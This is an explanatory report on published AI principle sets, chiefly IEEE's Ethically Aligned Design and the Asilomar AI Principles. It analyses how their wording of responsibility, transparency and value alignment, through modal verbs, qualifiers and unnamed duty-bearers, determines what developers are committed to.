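# Responsibility, value alignment and transparency in principle sets for autonomous AI: how the principles are worded and what they commit developers to

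## What are these principle sets, and where did they come from?

A principle set is a short published list of general statements about how people should design, build or use artificial intelligence. The best-known lists have between five and 23 entries, most of them one sentence long. Research funders, engineering bodies, conferences, governments and companies have all published them, the great majority since 2016. Three ideas matter most in this report. Responsibility, which drafters also call accountability, means that someone should answer for what an AI system does. Transparency means that people should be able to find out how and why the system acted as it did. Value alignment, which is much less common than the other two, means that the system's goals and behaviour should accord with human values.

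Two sets have become standard examples of such principles. A programme of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) in three versions between 2016 and 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The two documents have different authors and different lists of principles, though people often confuse them.

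### Soft law and the four kinds of text

Nobody can take a company to court simply for breaching an Asilomar Principle. Lawyers class such principles as soft law, which *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Government can directly enforce hard law. In *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (ASU News, 2021), Josh Abbott, who runs a law and science centre at Arizona State University, lists its forms as statutes, regulations, executive orders, court decisions and local ordinances.

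Marchant's category includes codes of conduct, certification schemes, private standards and even Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics from 1942, since those had no legal authority either. It groups together texts that differ in who writes them and who has to follow them, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

The body that writes a principle set addresses a whole field, usually without any power over the people who work in it. A company commitment applies only to the firm that writes it. In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles that the company would follow in its AI work, and Microsoft and IBM also published lists. In each case the firm is both the author and the duty-bearer (the party that has to act), and it has made its promise in public.

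A technical standard is a document that a standards body adopts through a formal procedure. It sets requirements that an auditor can check a product or process against, and a product conforms if it meets every mandatory requirement. Standards are still soft law, because firms are normally free to ignore them. IEEE gives the example of an organisation that wants to show a regulator that it conforms with six IEEE standards. To do the same with a list of one-sentence principles, the organisation would first have to decide what counts as meeting each one.

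Statutes are hard law, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to 2019 guidelines by a European Commission expert group. An idea can therefore start in guidelines and end up in law. Transparency is stated in a sentence in EAD, and it is also part of the title of IBM's published principles, the subject of an IEEE standard and a legal obligation under the AI Act. Developers have to do something different in each case, even though the word is the same.

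Marchant argued in 2019 that so much of this material took the form of soft law because AI cuts across industries and agency jurisdictions, AI develops faster than agencies can make rules, and governments did not want to hold back an industry in which they were competing with one another. Organizations can also write or revise soft law quickly and apply it across borders. He still thought it a second-best solution, and expected no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time". That was a reasonable expectation, since in 2018 the European Commission had chosen guidelines over new rules and a UK House of Lords committee had recommended a voluntary code. The EU's AI Act followed about five years after his paper.

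### The Principles of Robotics

The earliest of these texts were about robots. South Korea's government started a robot ethics charter in 2007 but, according to Marchant, never posted a final version. In September 2010 two British public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group produced five rules for designers, builders and users of robots, plus seven looser messages for researchers. The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) reprinted them in a journal article, *Principles of robotics*, with only minor corrections.

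The group started from Asimov's laws and rejected them. They argued that the laws do not work in practice because a robot cannot know all the ways a human might come to harm. Their deeper objection was that Asimov's laws are orders to robots, while real laws have to bind the people who design and use robots. The second rule therefore begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Following from this, the fifth rule is that, in the plain-language version, it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. The group thought robots should be like cars, for which Britain keeps a register of who is responsible, rather than like dogs and cats, for which it has no equivalent.

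The fourth rule already covers transparency, though in a sense that later readers may not expect. Under it, designers should not build robots that deceive vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The worry was that a manufacturer could sell a toy that seems to have feelings, then charge the family for looking after those feelings. A robot could satisfy this rule even if nobody could tell why it turned left. No rule covers value alignment, and the nearest thing to one is a clause in the second rule on complying with existing law and with fundamental rights and freedoms.

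Boden and colleagues did not intend the rules as "hard-and-fast laws" and described them as a living document, but the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Alan Winfield, a Bristol roboticist who co-wrote the rules, became founding chair of the IEEE committee that wrote EAD's General Principles. In a 2016 Robohub post, *Ethically Aligned Design*, he called the British text the IEEE initiative's "modest but influential predecessor". His co-author Joanna Bryson later co-chaired another IEEE committee.

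### Three versions of Ethically Aligned Design

IEEE is a professional association with more than 420,000 members, and its standards arm is responsible for the specification behind Wi-Fi. IEEE launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in April 2016, with the stated hope of getting past both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded the technology. (The initiative avoids the term "AI" as too vague and writes A/IS, for autonomous and intelligent systems.)

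Version 1 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) came out on 13 December as a request for comments. It had more than a hundred contributors, and its recommendations were only "candidate" ones. Its General Principles were four questions about human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. The question on responsibility was how to assure that AI and autonomous systems are accountable.

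Version 2 came out in December 2017, again as a draft for comment. Explore AI Ethics (2017) reproduced its principles, which were still partly worded as questions. Since the first version a year before, the committee had added well-being to the list and renamed responsibility as accountability. It had also shifted accountability from the systems themselves to their designers, manufacturers, owners and operators, the same correction the British group had made to Asimov.

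With the First Edition, in 2019, the committees dropped the questions and the word "candidate". The book runs to nearly 300 pages, and at its head stand eight General Principles:

1. Human Rights
2. Well-being
3. Data Agency
4. Effectiveness
5. Transparency
6. Accountability
7. Awareness of Misuse
8. Competence

The committee gave some background and one or more recommendations for each principle. Three chapters were left out of the edition because of timing: autonomous weapons, extended reality, and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human ability in all areas. Version 1 had included a section on the safety of such systems.

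EAD is published by IEEE but is not an IEEE standard. A notice in the document says that its views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position. The board of governors of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed the First Edition and offered it to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance", so nobody is obliged to follow it. The standards that came from the initiative are separate documents with their own working groups.

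### The Asilomar conference

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In early January 2017, a few weeks after IEEE released version 1, it gathered leading AI researchers and others at the Asilomar conference centre in California. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and whose three founders all took part, described the meeting as a sequel to one the institute held in Puerto Rico in 2015. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering, and Marchant credits that meeting with pioneering the soft-law approach to a new technology.

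The product was a list of 23 principles. By the account in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), each one had the support of at least 90% of the participants. The list has three groups:

- Research Issues (principles 1 to 5)
- Ethics and Values (6 to 18)
- Longer-term Issues (19 to 23)

The list of principles has no accompanying chapters or recommendations, but it has 5,720 signatures on the institute's own page. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces the text of a California resolution proposed in June 2023, which divides the same total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. A signature expresses support for the list but does not bind the signatory's employer.

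### Where the three ideas appear

The quickest way to tell the two texts apart is that the Asilomar list has a principle called value alignment, number 10, and EAD's First Edition does not. Anyone who cites "the IEEE principle of value alignment" has mixed up the sources. EAD does include the idea elsewhere. The first of its three "pillars", the broad commitments behind the principles, is that systems should respect human rights and align with human values, and a whole chapter deals with embedding a community's norms in a machine.

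| Text | Responsibility | Value alignment | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Robotics (2010) | Rules 2 and 5 | No rule; rule 2 covers law and rights | Rule 4, on a robot's machine nature |
| EAD version 1 (2016) | A question on accountable systems | No principle; a section on embedding values | A question on transparent systems |
| Asilomar Principles (2017) | Principle 9, Responsibility | Principle 10, Value Alignment | Principles 7 and 8, Failure Transparency and Judicial Transparency |
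| EAD First Edition (2019) | Principle 6, Accountability | No principle; first pillar and a chapter | Principle 5, Transparency |

The texts are easy to confuse because they appeared within weeks of each other, share much of their vocabulary, and involved some of the same people. Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice chair of the IEEE initiative's executive committee, and Francesca Rossi sat on that committee and co-chaired the group on embedding values. The Future of Life Institute quotes both women among the researchers who signed the Asilomar Principles.

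Principles with the same label can differ in scope. Asilomar's two transparency principles apply when a system has caused harm or has played a part in a judicial decision, while EAD's applies to any decision by any system.

### How many sets there are

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none came from an individual African or South American country.

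The three researchers sorted the documents' principles under eleven headings. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Value alignment is not among the eleven headings or the narrower terms they grouped under them, which suggests that the label was fairly particular to Asilomar at the time.

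These figures need careful interpretation because the survey counts documents, and Jobin and colleagues list version 2 and the First Edition of EAD as separate entries. Their heading of responsibility also covers accountability, liability and "acting with integrity", so a promise to behave well and a statement about who pays for damage both count towards the 60. They also report wide disagreement over what each principle means and whom it concerns. For a developer, the most revealing figure may be that only three of the 84 documents were aimed specifically at developers or designers outside the issuing organisation, while 13 named no audience.

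Later counts are bigger. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), an analysis of earlier reviews, includes a 2023 review that found 17 principles across 200 guidelines. Tech Monitor reported that a team at Arizona State University, using the broader category of soft law, found 634 AI programmes from between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. The totals aren't directly comparable because each team used different criteria for what to include, but they show that EAD and the Asilomar Principles came at the very start of a rapid increase.

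### What IEEE is doing now

The Asilomar list has not changed, but the IEEE programme has. Its executive committee agreed in 2023 on a new phase, the Global Initiative 2.0, which now emphasises safety. IEEE plans a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", which argues that developers should build safety into systems, including generative models, from the outset instead of identifying risks and then reducing them. The organisers call this a "Safety First Principle". On the page that announces it, they name the principle and give its purpose, but they do not state it in one sentence the way they stated each of the eight principles of 2019.

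This is a change of emphasis. None of those eight principles has safety in its title, and the word "safe" occurs in only one of the eight sentences, the one on the competence of operators. Asilomar, by contrast, had a principle called Safety from the beginning. IEEE also concedes that people often misunderstand safety, a settled notion in reliability engineering, when they apply it to systems that are part technology and part social institution.

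Besides the report, the new phase has four lines of work. One group is exploring a further family of standards for generative AI and large language models. Others are to produce toolkits for industry and government, build a community of "AI Safety Champions", and run a campaign to raise awareness of the existing 7000 series.

That series is the initiative's most concrete legacy. It began in 2016 with three projects: IEEE 7000 on handling ethical concerns during design, IEEE 7001 on transparency, and IEEE 7002 on data privacy. By 2019 there were fourteen, and Marchant reported that working groups were due to finish them all by the end of 2021. The standard on well-being metrics came out in 2020, and 7000 and 7001 in 2021, but others were late. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* dates the standard on machine-readable privacy terms to 2025. Newer work goes beyond single topics, and in April 2026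 an IEEE working group approved the first draft of P8000.1, a standard method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy.

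## What do "shall", "should" and the other words in a principle mean?

Most principles are one sentence long, so small choices of wording determine how much they require. "Developers shall test their systems" imposes a duty on developers, while "Systems should be tested where feasible" only recommends testing, without specifying who should do it, and allows an exception where testing isn't feasible. Standards bodies define "shall", "should" and a few similar words for their own documents. The people who draft AI principles have adopted these words, mostly without the definitions.

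### How to take a principle apart

It helps to look for six things in a principle:

- the duty-bearer, who has to act
- the modal verb, such as "shall" or "should", which sets how strong the demand is
- the action
- the object of the action
- the scope, meaning the systems, people or situations that the sentence covers
- any qualifier, meaning a phrase that weakens the demand or makes it conditional

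A recommendation under Principle 4 (effectiveness) of IEEE's EAD First Edition has nearly all of these parts. It opens with the qualifier "To the extent warranted by specific circumstances". The duty-bearers are operators, whom the committee defines as people with expertise specific to using A/IS, so a family with a robot vacuum cleaner would not be included. The verb is "should", the action is to follow, and the object is the measurement guidance that comes with the system. That guidance covers which metrics to obtain, how and when to obtain them, and how to respond to the results. The scope is implied, and is presumably any system that comes with such guidance.

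Both creators and operators have discretion under this sentence. Creators write the guidance, so they decide how much work it involves, and operators decide how much of it their circumstances warrant. An operator who ignored the guidance completely could still argue that the circumstances had not called for it, and nothing in the sentence would establish whether that was true.

Small words can change what a principle requires. Under Principle 2, creators adopt human well-being as "a primary success criterion". Because the committee wrote "a" and not "the", a company can keep profit as another. Principle 6 covers "all decisions" in the list at the front of the book, but the heading of its own section says only "decisions", so whether trivial decisions count depends on which version a developer reads.

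### The four verbs in an IEEE standard

In its operations manual, the IEEE Standards Association, or IEEE SA, defines four verbs for the people who write technical standards:

- "Shall" marks a mandatory requirement, from which no deviation is allowed. It equals "is required to".
- "Should" marks a recommendation. Either one of several possibilities is particularly suitable, or a course of action is preferable but not compulsory. It equals "is recommended that".
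- "May" marks a permission within the limits of the standard. It equals "is permitted to".
- "Can" marks a possibility or a capability. It equals "is able to".

People blur "can" and "may" in everyday English. "Users can switch the robot off" describes the robot, and is false if the robot has no off switch. "Users may switch the robot off" gives users permission, which they would still have without a switch but couldn't use.

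The definition of "shall" also sets a condition, since people have to follow the requirement strictly "in order to conform to the standard". A company can ignore every "shall" in the document without breaking any rule unless it has chosen to claim conformity, or a customer or a law has pushed it to do so.

Drafters of IEEE standards are not allowed to use "must" for a requirement. In the style manual, IEEE SA (2021) reserves "must" for unavoidable situations and "will" for statements of fact. The manual does not follow this everywhere, since the notice it supplies for the first page of every draft states that the document "must not" be used as a basis for claims of conformance. The operations manual uses "shall not" for the same rule.

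*The Editorial Process*, a set of IEEE SA training slides for working groups, also pairs verbs with types of document. "Shall" goes with standards, which contain mandatory requirements; "should" with recommended practices, which present the procedures that IEEE prefers; and "may" with guides, which suggest alternative approaches without clearly recommending any. A document can mix the verbs, but the predominant one has to match its type.

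According to the same slides, even a standard may use "shall" only in its normative parts. These are the parts a user needs to implement the standard, and an auditor judges conformity by them. Everything else, including the introduction and most notes, is informative.

### ISO, the internet and "must"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use the same four verbs. ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011), from an older edition of their drafting rules, explains that they avoid "must" because readers might confuse a document's requirements with external legal obligations. ISO's guidance for its standards writers adds that everyone must obey the law, while using an ISO standard is voluntary, so a standard is not allowed to require its users to comply with the law. ETSI, the European telecommunications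 standards body, allows "must" in its documents only in direct quotations.

So "must" is not a stronger "shall". In this tradition it signals that the demand comes from a different authority.

Internet engineers take their definitions of these words from RFC 2119, a short memo that Scott Bradner wrote in 1997 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's main protocols. MUST, SHALL and REQUIRED all mean that something is an absolute requirement, while MAY means that it is truly optional. A 2017 update limited these meanings to words in capital letters.

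| What the drafter wants to express | IEEE and ISO/IEC | RFC 2119 |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement | shall | MUST, SHALL, REQUIRED |
| A recommendation | should | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED |
| A permission | may | MAY, OPTIONAL |
| An ability or possibility | can | no keyword |
| A constraint from outside the document | must | no keyword |

The difference between the two meanings of "should", in the second row, is the most useful one for a reader of AI principles. IEEE's "should" leaves the reader free to do something else without explaining why. Under RFC 2119, a person may ignore a SHOULD only for valid reasons in particular circumstances, and only after understanding and weighing the full implications. Under the principle "Developers should record the sources of their training data", a developer who keeps no record has declined advice if the word has IEEE's meaning, but needs a good reason if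 it has RFC 2119's. Principle sets rarely state which meaning they use, and a company under criticism will naturally prefer IEEE's.

RFC 2119 also restricts the use of its strongest words. OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, quotes the memo's instruction to use them "with care and sparingly", and only where systems need them to work together or where behaviour could cause harm. OASIS lets its committees use either the internet's keywords or the ISO/IEC verbs, but not both in one document. Most AI principle sets follow neither system.

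### "Shall" in a document that is not a standard

EAD comes from IEEE, which has these definitions. Seven of the eight headline principles in the First Edition use "shall", and the eighth, on transparency, uses "should always". The committee describes the principles as "imperatives". A reader who knew IEEE's definitions and saw only the list would conclude that it contained seven mandatory requirements and one recommendation.

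EAD is guidance "for consideration" and not a standard, so a product cannot conform to it and no auditor can certify that it does. The condition in IEEE's definition of "shall" therefore never applies.

Other parts of the book make the principles weaker still. The executive summary introduces the list by saying that the design of A/IS "should be guided by the following General Principles", so the seven uses of "shall" in the list are subject to a "should". Elsewhere, IEEE says organisations and individuals can adopt aspects of the work "at their discretion at any time", and it accepts no liability for damage from applying a recommendation. None of the recommendations under the eight principles contains "shall". They use "should" or a plain imperative, except for one "must", which applies to "society".

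EAD probably uses "shall" partly out of habit, since many contributors were engineers. The choice may also have been practical, because IEEE expected some of EAD's content to go into formal standards work, where a sentence with "shall" is already in the right form. "Shall" also has an older, moral use, as in the Ten Commandments, which fits a list of imperatives better than IEEE's definition does.

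None of EAD's eight principles is binding, so the "should" in the transparency principle doesn't make it weaker than the other seven. In practice, a developer can treat each headline as a "should" in IEEE's sense.

Legislators also use "shall". Lara Lawniczak and Christoph Benzmüller, who study how to translate legal texts into formal logic that a computer can check, found in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) that the Act mainly uses "shall" for obligations and "shall not" for prohibitions, while permissions take "may" or "are empowered to". These verbs look just like EAD's, but providers cannot opt out of the Act by declining to claim conformity.

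### A worked example: Principle 7 on misuse

Principle 7, "Awareness of Misuse", is the one whose headline differs most from the text under it. Under the headline, creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" of a system "in operation".

In EAD, creators are the people who design and manufacture a system. The principle places no duty on operators, although they are present when somebody misuses the system. "Guard against" could mean preventing misuse or only taking precautions, which is much less work. The duty covers "all potential" misuses and risks, limited only by "in operation".

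No one can meet this requirement if it is read literally. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has more potential misuses than its makers could list, let alone block. Lawmakers usually avoid the problem by limiting the duty to what a competent person could have predicted. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". IEEE's own editors would also have objected if EAD had been a standard. In its guidance on "absolute" verbiage, IEEE SA tells drafters to avoid guarantees wherever unforeseen circumstances could change the outcome. It suggests replacing "to prevent" with "to reduce", and "to ensure safety" with "to improve safety".

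Two recommendations follow the headline. The first is addressed to creators and asks for much less:

| Part | Headline | First recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | Creators | Creators |
| Modal verb | shall | should |
| Action | guard against | be aware of; design to minimise |
| Object | misuses and risks | methods of misuse; opportunities for misuse |
| Scope | all potential cases, in operation | not stated |
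| Qualifier | none | none |

The headline uses "shall", but the first recommendation uses "should". The recommendation also replaces guarding against misuse with knowing its methods and leaving as few openings for it as possible, and it omits risks other than misuse, such as an ordinary malfunction. The second recommendation is to raise public awareness through ethics education and, for example, workshops that police officers could run on safe use of A/IS, but it names no one who has to organise this. The principle's title describes these recommendations quite well, but its headline does not match them.

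The difference matters for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated deliberately offensive users and is one of the committee's examples. This was clearly a potential misuse, because it happened, so Microsoft failed under the headline if "guard against" means "prevent". Under the recommendation, Microsoft would pass if the team knew that users might manipulate a chatbot in this way and had designed it to leave them few chances. A careful team could do both and still see its product misused.

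A technical standard separates normative from informative text, so readers can tell which sentences are binding. EAD has no such division. A company can therefore cite the recommendation to show that it follows Principle 7, even if a critic quotes the headline against it.

### Who has to act?

Principle 7 does at least name its duty-bearer. Five of EAD's eight headlines do, and in each case it is creators, or creators and operators. The headlines on human rights, transparency and accountability name no one. Two of them state that systems "shall be created and operated" in some way, without specifying by whom. The third states that the basis of a decision should be discoverable, without specifying who must make it so. EAD's headlines therefore name no duty-bearer for two of the three ideas that this report follows.

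*Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (Griffin et al., 2025) examined 87 ethics guidelines for AI to see whom they expect to act. It used transitivity analysis, a method from linguistics that identifies who does what to whom in each clause. For each word that expresses a norm, the study recorded the word's grammatical role and which agent, if any, the text made responsible. This produced 6,935 statements, about 80 per guideline.

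Griffin and colleagues found 11 kinds of agent in the guidelines, most often deployers, developers and AI systems. The guidelines overwhelmingly implied the responsibilities of developers and deployers instead of stating them, and seldom made "developers" the subject of the verb. Even so, they more often described what these groups ought to do than what they do. The researchers conclude that turning principles into practice is not the only difficulty with such guidelines. They think the trouble starts earlier, with how guideline writers conceive of ethical agency.

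Grammar alone can't prove that anyone was misled, since a software team may know that "the data should be checked" means them. The study's two terms for missing agents, backgrounding and suppression, help to separate harmless cases from serious ones. In discourse analysis, a writer backgrounds an agent by leaving it out of a sentence when the reader can identify it from elsewhere in the text, and suppresses it by leaving it out of the text entirely.

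EAD has examples of both. Under Principle 4, "Operators should be advised how to interpret the results" doesn't name the adviser. But two recommendations earlier, the committee tells creators to provide guidance on interpreting the metrics, so the adviser is presumably the creator. This is backgrounding, and the reader can quickly work out who is meant. Under Principle 1, governance frameworks "should be established" to oversee the use of A/IS. The sentence mentions standards and regulatory bodies only as things to set up, and it doesn't assign that task to governments, IEEE or anyone else, so nobody can be said to have failed to do it.

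The oddest case is the fourth recommendation under Principle 6, that systems for registration and record-keeping "should be established" so that people can always find out who is legally responsible for a particular system. The next sentence tells creators and operators what to register, but the recommendation doesn't specify who is responsible for running the register.

Making the machine the subject of a sentence also leaves out the human. In the headline of Principle 2, creators adopt well-being as a criterion, but the recommendation below it reads "A/IS should prioritize human well-being as an outcome in all system designs". Systems do not usually design themselves, so the reader has to infer that the recommendation is meant for designers. Griffin and colleagues found that AI systems are among the three most common agents, which suggests that many drafters write this way.

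Engineers may be slow to notice when a principle doesn't say who must act, because the passive is normal in their documents. IEEE SA discourages personal pronouns in standards, and one of the replacements it offers for "He should turn the switch to the off position" is "The switch should be turned to the off position." This does little harm in a standard, because whoever claims that a product conforms has to show that it meets each requirement, so it is clear who is responsible. No one makes a comparable claim for a principle, so if the wording omits who is responsible, readers can't identify them from a claim of conformity.

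Statutes also contain sentences like this. Article 8 of the AI Act says that high-risk AI systems "shall comply" with a set of requirements, which places the duty grammatically on the software. Article 16 makes providers responsible for their systems' compliance. Lawniczak and Benzmüller argue that a formal version of the law has to distinguish obligations like those in Article 16, which apply only to a particular type of agent, from general obligations. A principle worded like Article 8 needs a second principle, like Article 16, that makes someone responsible for the system's compliance, and most principle sets have no room for one.

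### What qualifiers take away

Even a principle with a named duty-bearer and a strong verb can ask for little if it has the wrong phrase attached. These are some common qualifiers, most of them from EAD's chapter on the General Principles:

| Qualifier | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| "to the extent possible" | Principle 4: industry bodies developing standards for measuring effectiveness | The duty to finish, since partial effort is enough |
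| "where possible" | Principle 6: legislatures and courts clarifying liability before deployment | The deadline |
| "to the extent warranted by specific circumstances" | Principle 4: operators following guidance on measurement | The default, since the operator first decides whether the guidance is worth following |
| "in appropriate circumstances" | Principle 8: creators letting operators override a system | Any answer to the question of when |
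| "for the foreseeable future" | Principle 1: not granting A/IS rights equal to human rights | Permanence |
| "if applicable" | Principle 6: registering a system's training data | Only the cases where there is nothing to register |
| "as far as is practicable" | Principles of Robotics, rule 2: complying with existing law and rights | Cases where complying is too difficult or expensive |
| "where feasible" | Common in policy documents | Cases where the duty-bearer thinks the cost too high |

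"If applicable" is harmless, because a system with no training data has none to register. "Where feasible" is weaker than "where possible", because feasibility usually depends on money and time. A company may be able to explain every decision its system makes and still call doing so infeasible because of the cost. The Principles of Robotics call for compliance with the law "as far as is practicable". People must obey the law even when that is impracticable, so the rule, taken literally, requires less than the law already does.

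Softening phrases also weaken a recommendation further when they are combined. In the last recommendation under Principle 4, industry associations, "to the extent possible", "should work toward developing standards" for measuring effectiveness. "To the extent possible" allows partial effort, "should" makes the action advisory, and "work toward" doesn't require the associations to finish any standards. An association could therefore claim to have followed the recommendation after holding one inconclusive meeting.

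Lawniczak and Benzmüller found similar phrases in the AI Act, among them "to the extent to which", "strictly necessary" and "at a minimum". They call such statements fuzzy because they are true to a degree, and suggest representing them in fuzzy logic, where a statement can have any value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). This describes the problem with "to the extent possible" fairly well. If an auditor reports that a company did 60% of something, somebody still has to decide whether 60% was all that was possible.

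Not every limiting phrase weakens a duty. "At a minimum", for example, sets a floor. A condition can also make a duty easier to enforce by fixing when it begins. Under Article 23 of the Act, importers must verify that a high-risk system conforms before they place it on the market. An inspector can therefore check whether the date of verification came before the date the system was placed on the market.

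Drafters can use qualifiers to state honestly what a principle requires. Principle 7 has none, and its headline is so demanding that the committee itself asked for something else in the text below it. Qualifiers are a concern when they leave a decision to the duty-bearer without giving any test for making it. "Reasonably foreseeable" also limits a duty, but an outsider can ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

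### Obligation, precision and delegation

The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal offer a way to put these observations together. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), they were writing about agreements between states, not about technology, but the scheme carries over easily. They rate an arrangement on three dimensions:

- Obligation is how far the arrangement legally binds those it addresses.
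- Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires.
- Delegation is how far a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply it.

Hard law is strong on all three. An arrangement that is weaker on at least one is soft law, so two texts can be soft for quite different reasons.

EAD's Principle 7 scores low on obligation despite the word "shall", because obligation in this sense depends on the text's legal status, not its grammar. It also scores low on precision, because "all potential misuses" doesn't specify what a creator must do. It scores zero on delegation, since no body has authority to decide what "guard against" means or whether a particular company has done it.

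For comparison, under Article 16 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems shall have a quality management system that complies with Article 17. Obligation is high because this is a statute. Precision is fairly high because Article 17 lists thirteen things the quality management system must cover, including data management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, though providers can scale the work to the size of their organisation. Delegation is also high. National authorities can investigate, and once the duty applies, a provider that breaches it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

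The Act is also more precise about what must happen when a system falls short. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Lawniczak and Benzmüller call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that arises only when somebody has broken another obligation. Principle 7 includes no such obligation, so it doesn't specify whether a creator who learns that people are misusing a system should warn users, issue a fix or switch it off.

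A technical standard carries as little obligation as a principle, but it is highly precise and often involves some delegation, because a certification body can examine a product and refuse a certificate. If a hospital writes such a standard into a purchase contract, the standard becomes binding and the supplier already knows what to build. If the hospital writes in Principle 7 instead, the supplier has a binding duty to guard against all potential misuses, but the two sides, or eventually a judge, still have to work out what that means.

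## How are the texts drafted, and how does the author shape the wording?

The headline of EAD's Principle 7 calls for creators to guard against "all potential" misuses, far more than the recommendations under it require. The document's earlier versions show that this gap had a lot to do with how a large group of volunteers rewrote its own questions as commands. Other principle sets came from a conference vote, an appointed expert group, negotiation between governments, or a company writing alone. Each procedure gives different people the power to block a sentence, and the wording tends to reflect who had that power.

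### Volunteer committees: from question to command

The committees behind EAD published it early to get corrections from the public. IEEE released version 1 in December 2016, invited public comments until 6 March 2017 and promised to publish them. Version 1 drew more than 200 pages of feedback, and version 2 drew over 300 more. The *Executive Summary* in the front matter of version 2 says the organisers had meant to accept or review every comment directly but were "(happily) overwhelmed". Instead, they set up a committee to write a glossary and recruited more widely.

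Many commenters had found version 1 "fairly 'Western'", and IEEE agreed, since the first hundred or so members came largely from North America and the European Union. In response, it added people from China, Japan, Brazil, Iran, Thailand and several other countries, and set up a new committee on classical ethics. This may be why the First Edition added a sentence to one of version 1's recommendations, saying that any method for turning legal obligations into technical ones should allow for "diverse cultural norms".

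IEEE explains that both drafts contained only "candidate recommendations" because its committees were still debating the options. Putting a question at the head of each principle also let the committees publish before their members agreed on the answers.

IEEE planned to have the committees vote on every candidate recommendation for the final version, using the consensus rules of its standards arm. Its account of the finished book describes a "vetting process" but gives no vote totals. The reviewers considered whether the chapters agreed with one another, how mature each one was, and whether it fitted IEEE's existing policy statements. Volunteers wrote the text, but the reviewers also took into account IEEE's own need to stay neutral, "and thus credible", in areas where it might later become active. IEEE's general counsel, Eileen Lach, had already reviewed all of version 2.

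Three of the principles changed as follows. (Version 1 calls the systems AI/AS, and the later versions call them A/IS.)

| Principle | Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017), executive summary | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | "How can we ensure that AI/AS do not infringe human rights?" | "Ensure they do not infringe on internationally recognized human rights" | Systems "shall be created and operated to respect, promote, and protect" those rights |
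| Transparency | "How can we ensure that AI/AS are transparent?" | "Ensure they operate in a transparent manner" | "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable" |
| Misuse | How can we "minimize the risks" of misuse? | "Minimize the risks of their misuse" | Creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" |

The change from version 1 to version 2 was partly mechanical, since deleting "How can we" from the question on human rights leaves an instruction. The outline by Explore AI Ethics shows that the chapter itself still had the question in version 2, so for a year the same principle was a question in one part of the document and an instruction in another.

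The deletion also removed "we", the sentence's only reference to who has the duty. The word is vague, but it at least suggests that the engineers writing the document included themselves. The headline in the First Edition has no equivalent. Version 2 did make one change that helps developers. It added "internationally recognized", which points to a known body of treaties rather than to whatever anyone chooses to call a right.

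The larger change came in 2019, when EAD's headline wording went from not infringing human rights to promoting and protecting them. A developer can avoid infringing people's rights by leaving them alone, but promoting and protecting them requires action. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which EAD lists as a resource, gives states the duty to protect human rights and companies the responsibility to respect them. EAD's headline makes no such division. A manufacturer of warehouse robots can see what it would mean to respect the rights of the people who work beside the robots, but would have trouble saying what its robots should do to promote human rights.

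The committee seems to have noticed the problem, because it asks for much less in the background under the headline. There it concedes that coding human rights directly into a system "may be difficult or impossible", suggests that engineers could adapt the UN's guidance for companies, and concludes that human rights should be part of the ethical risk assessment, which a company can carry out and show to others.

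As the headline grew between version 1 and the First Edition, some of the firmer material under it disappeared. In version 1, where the principle was titled "Human Benefit", IEEE's *General Principles* included two demands in the background: that systems must be "verifiably safe and secure", and that it must always be possible to discover the root cause of any harm. The first candidate recommendation called for oversight of accident investigation. The First Edition's section on human rights has none of these, although its first recommendation mentions traceability. Its two new recommendations are that systems should always be subordinate to human judgment and control, and that nobody should grant them rights equal to human rights for the foreseeable future.

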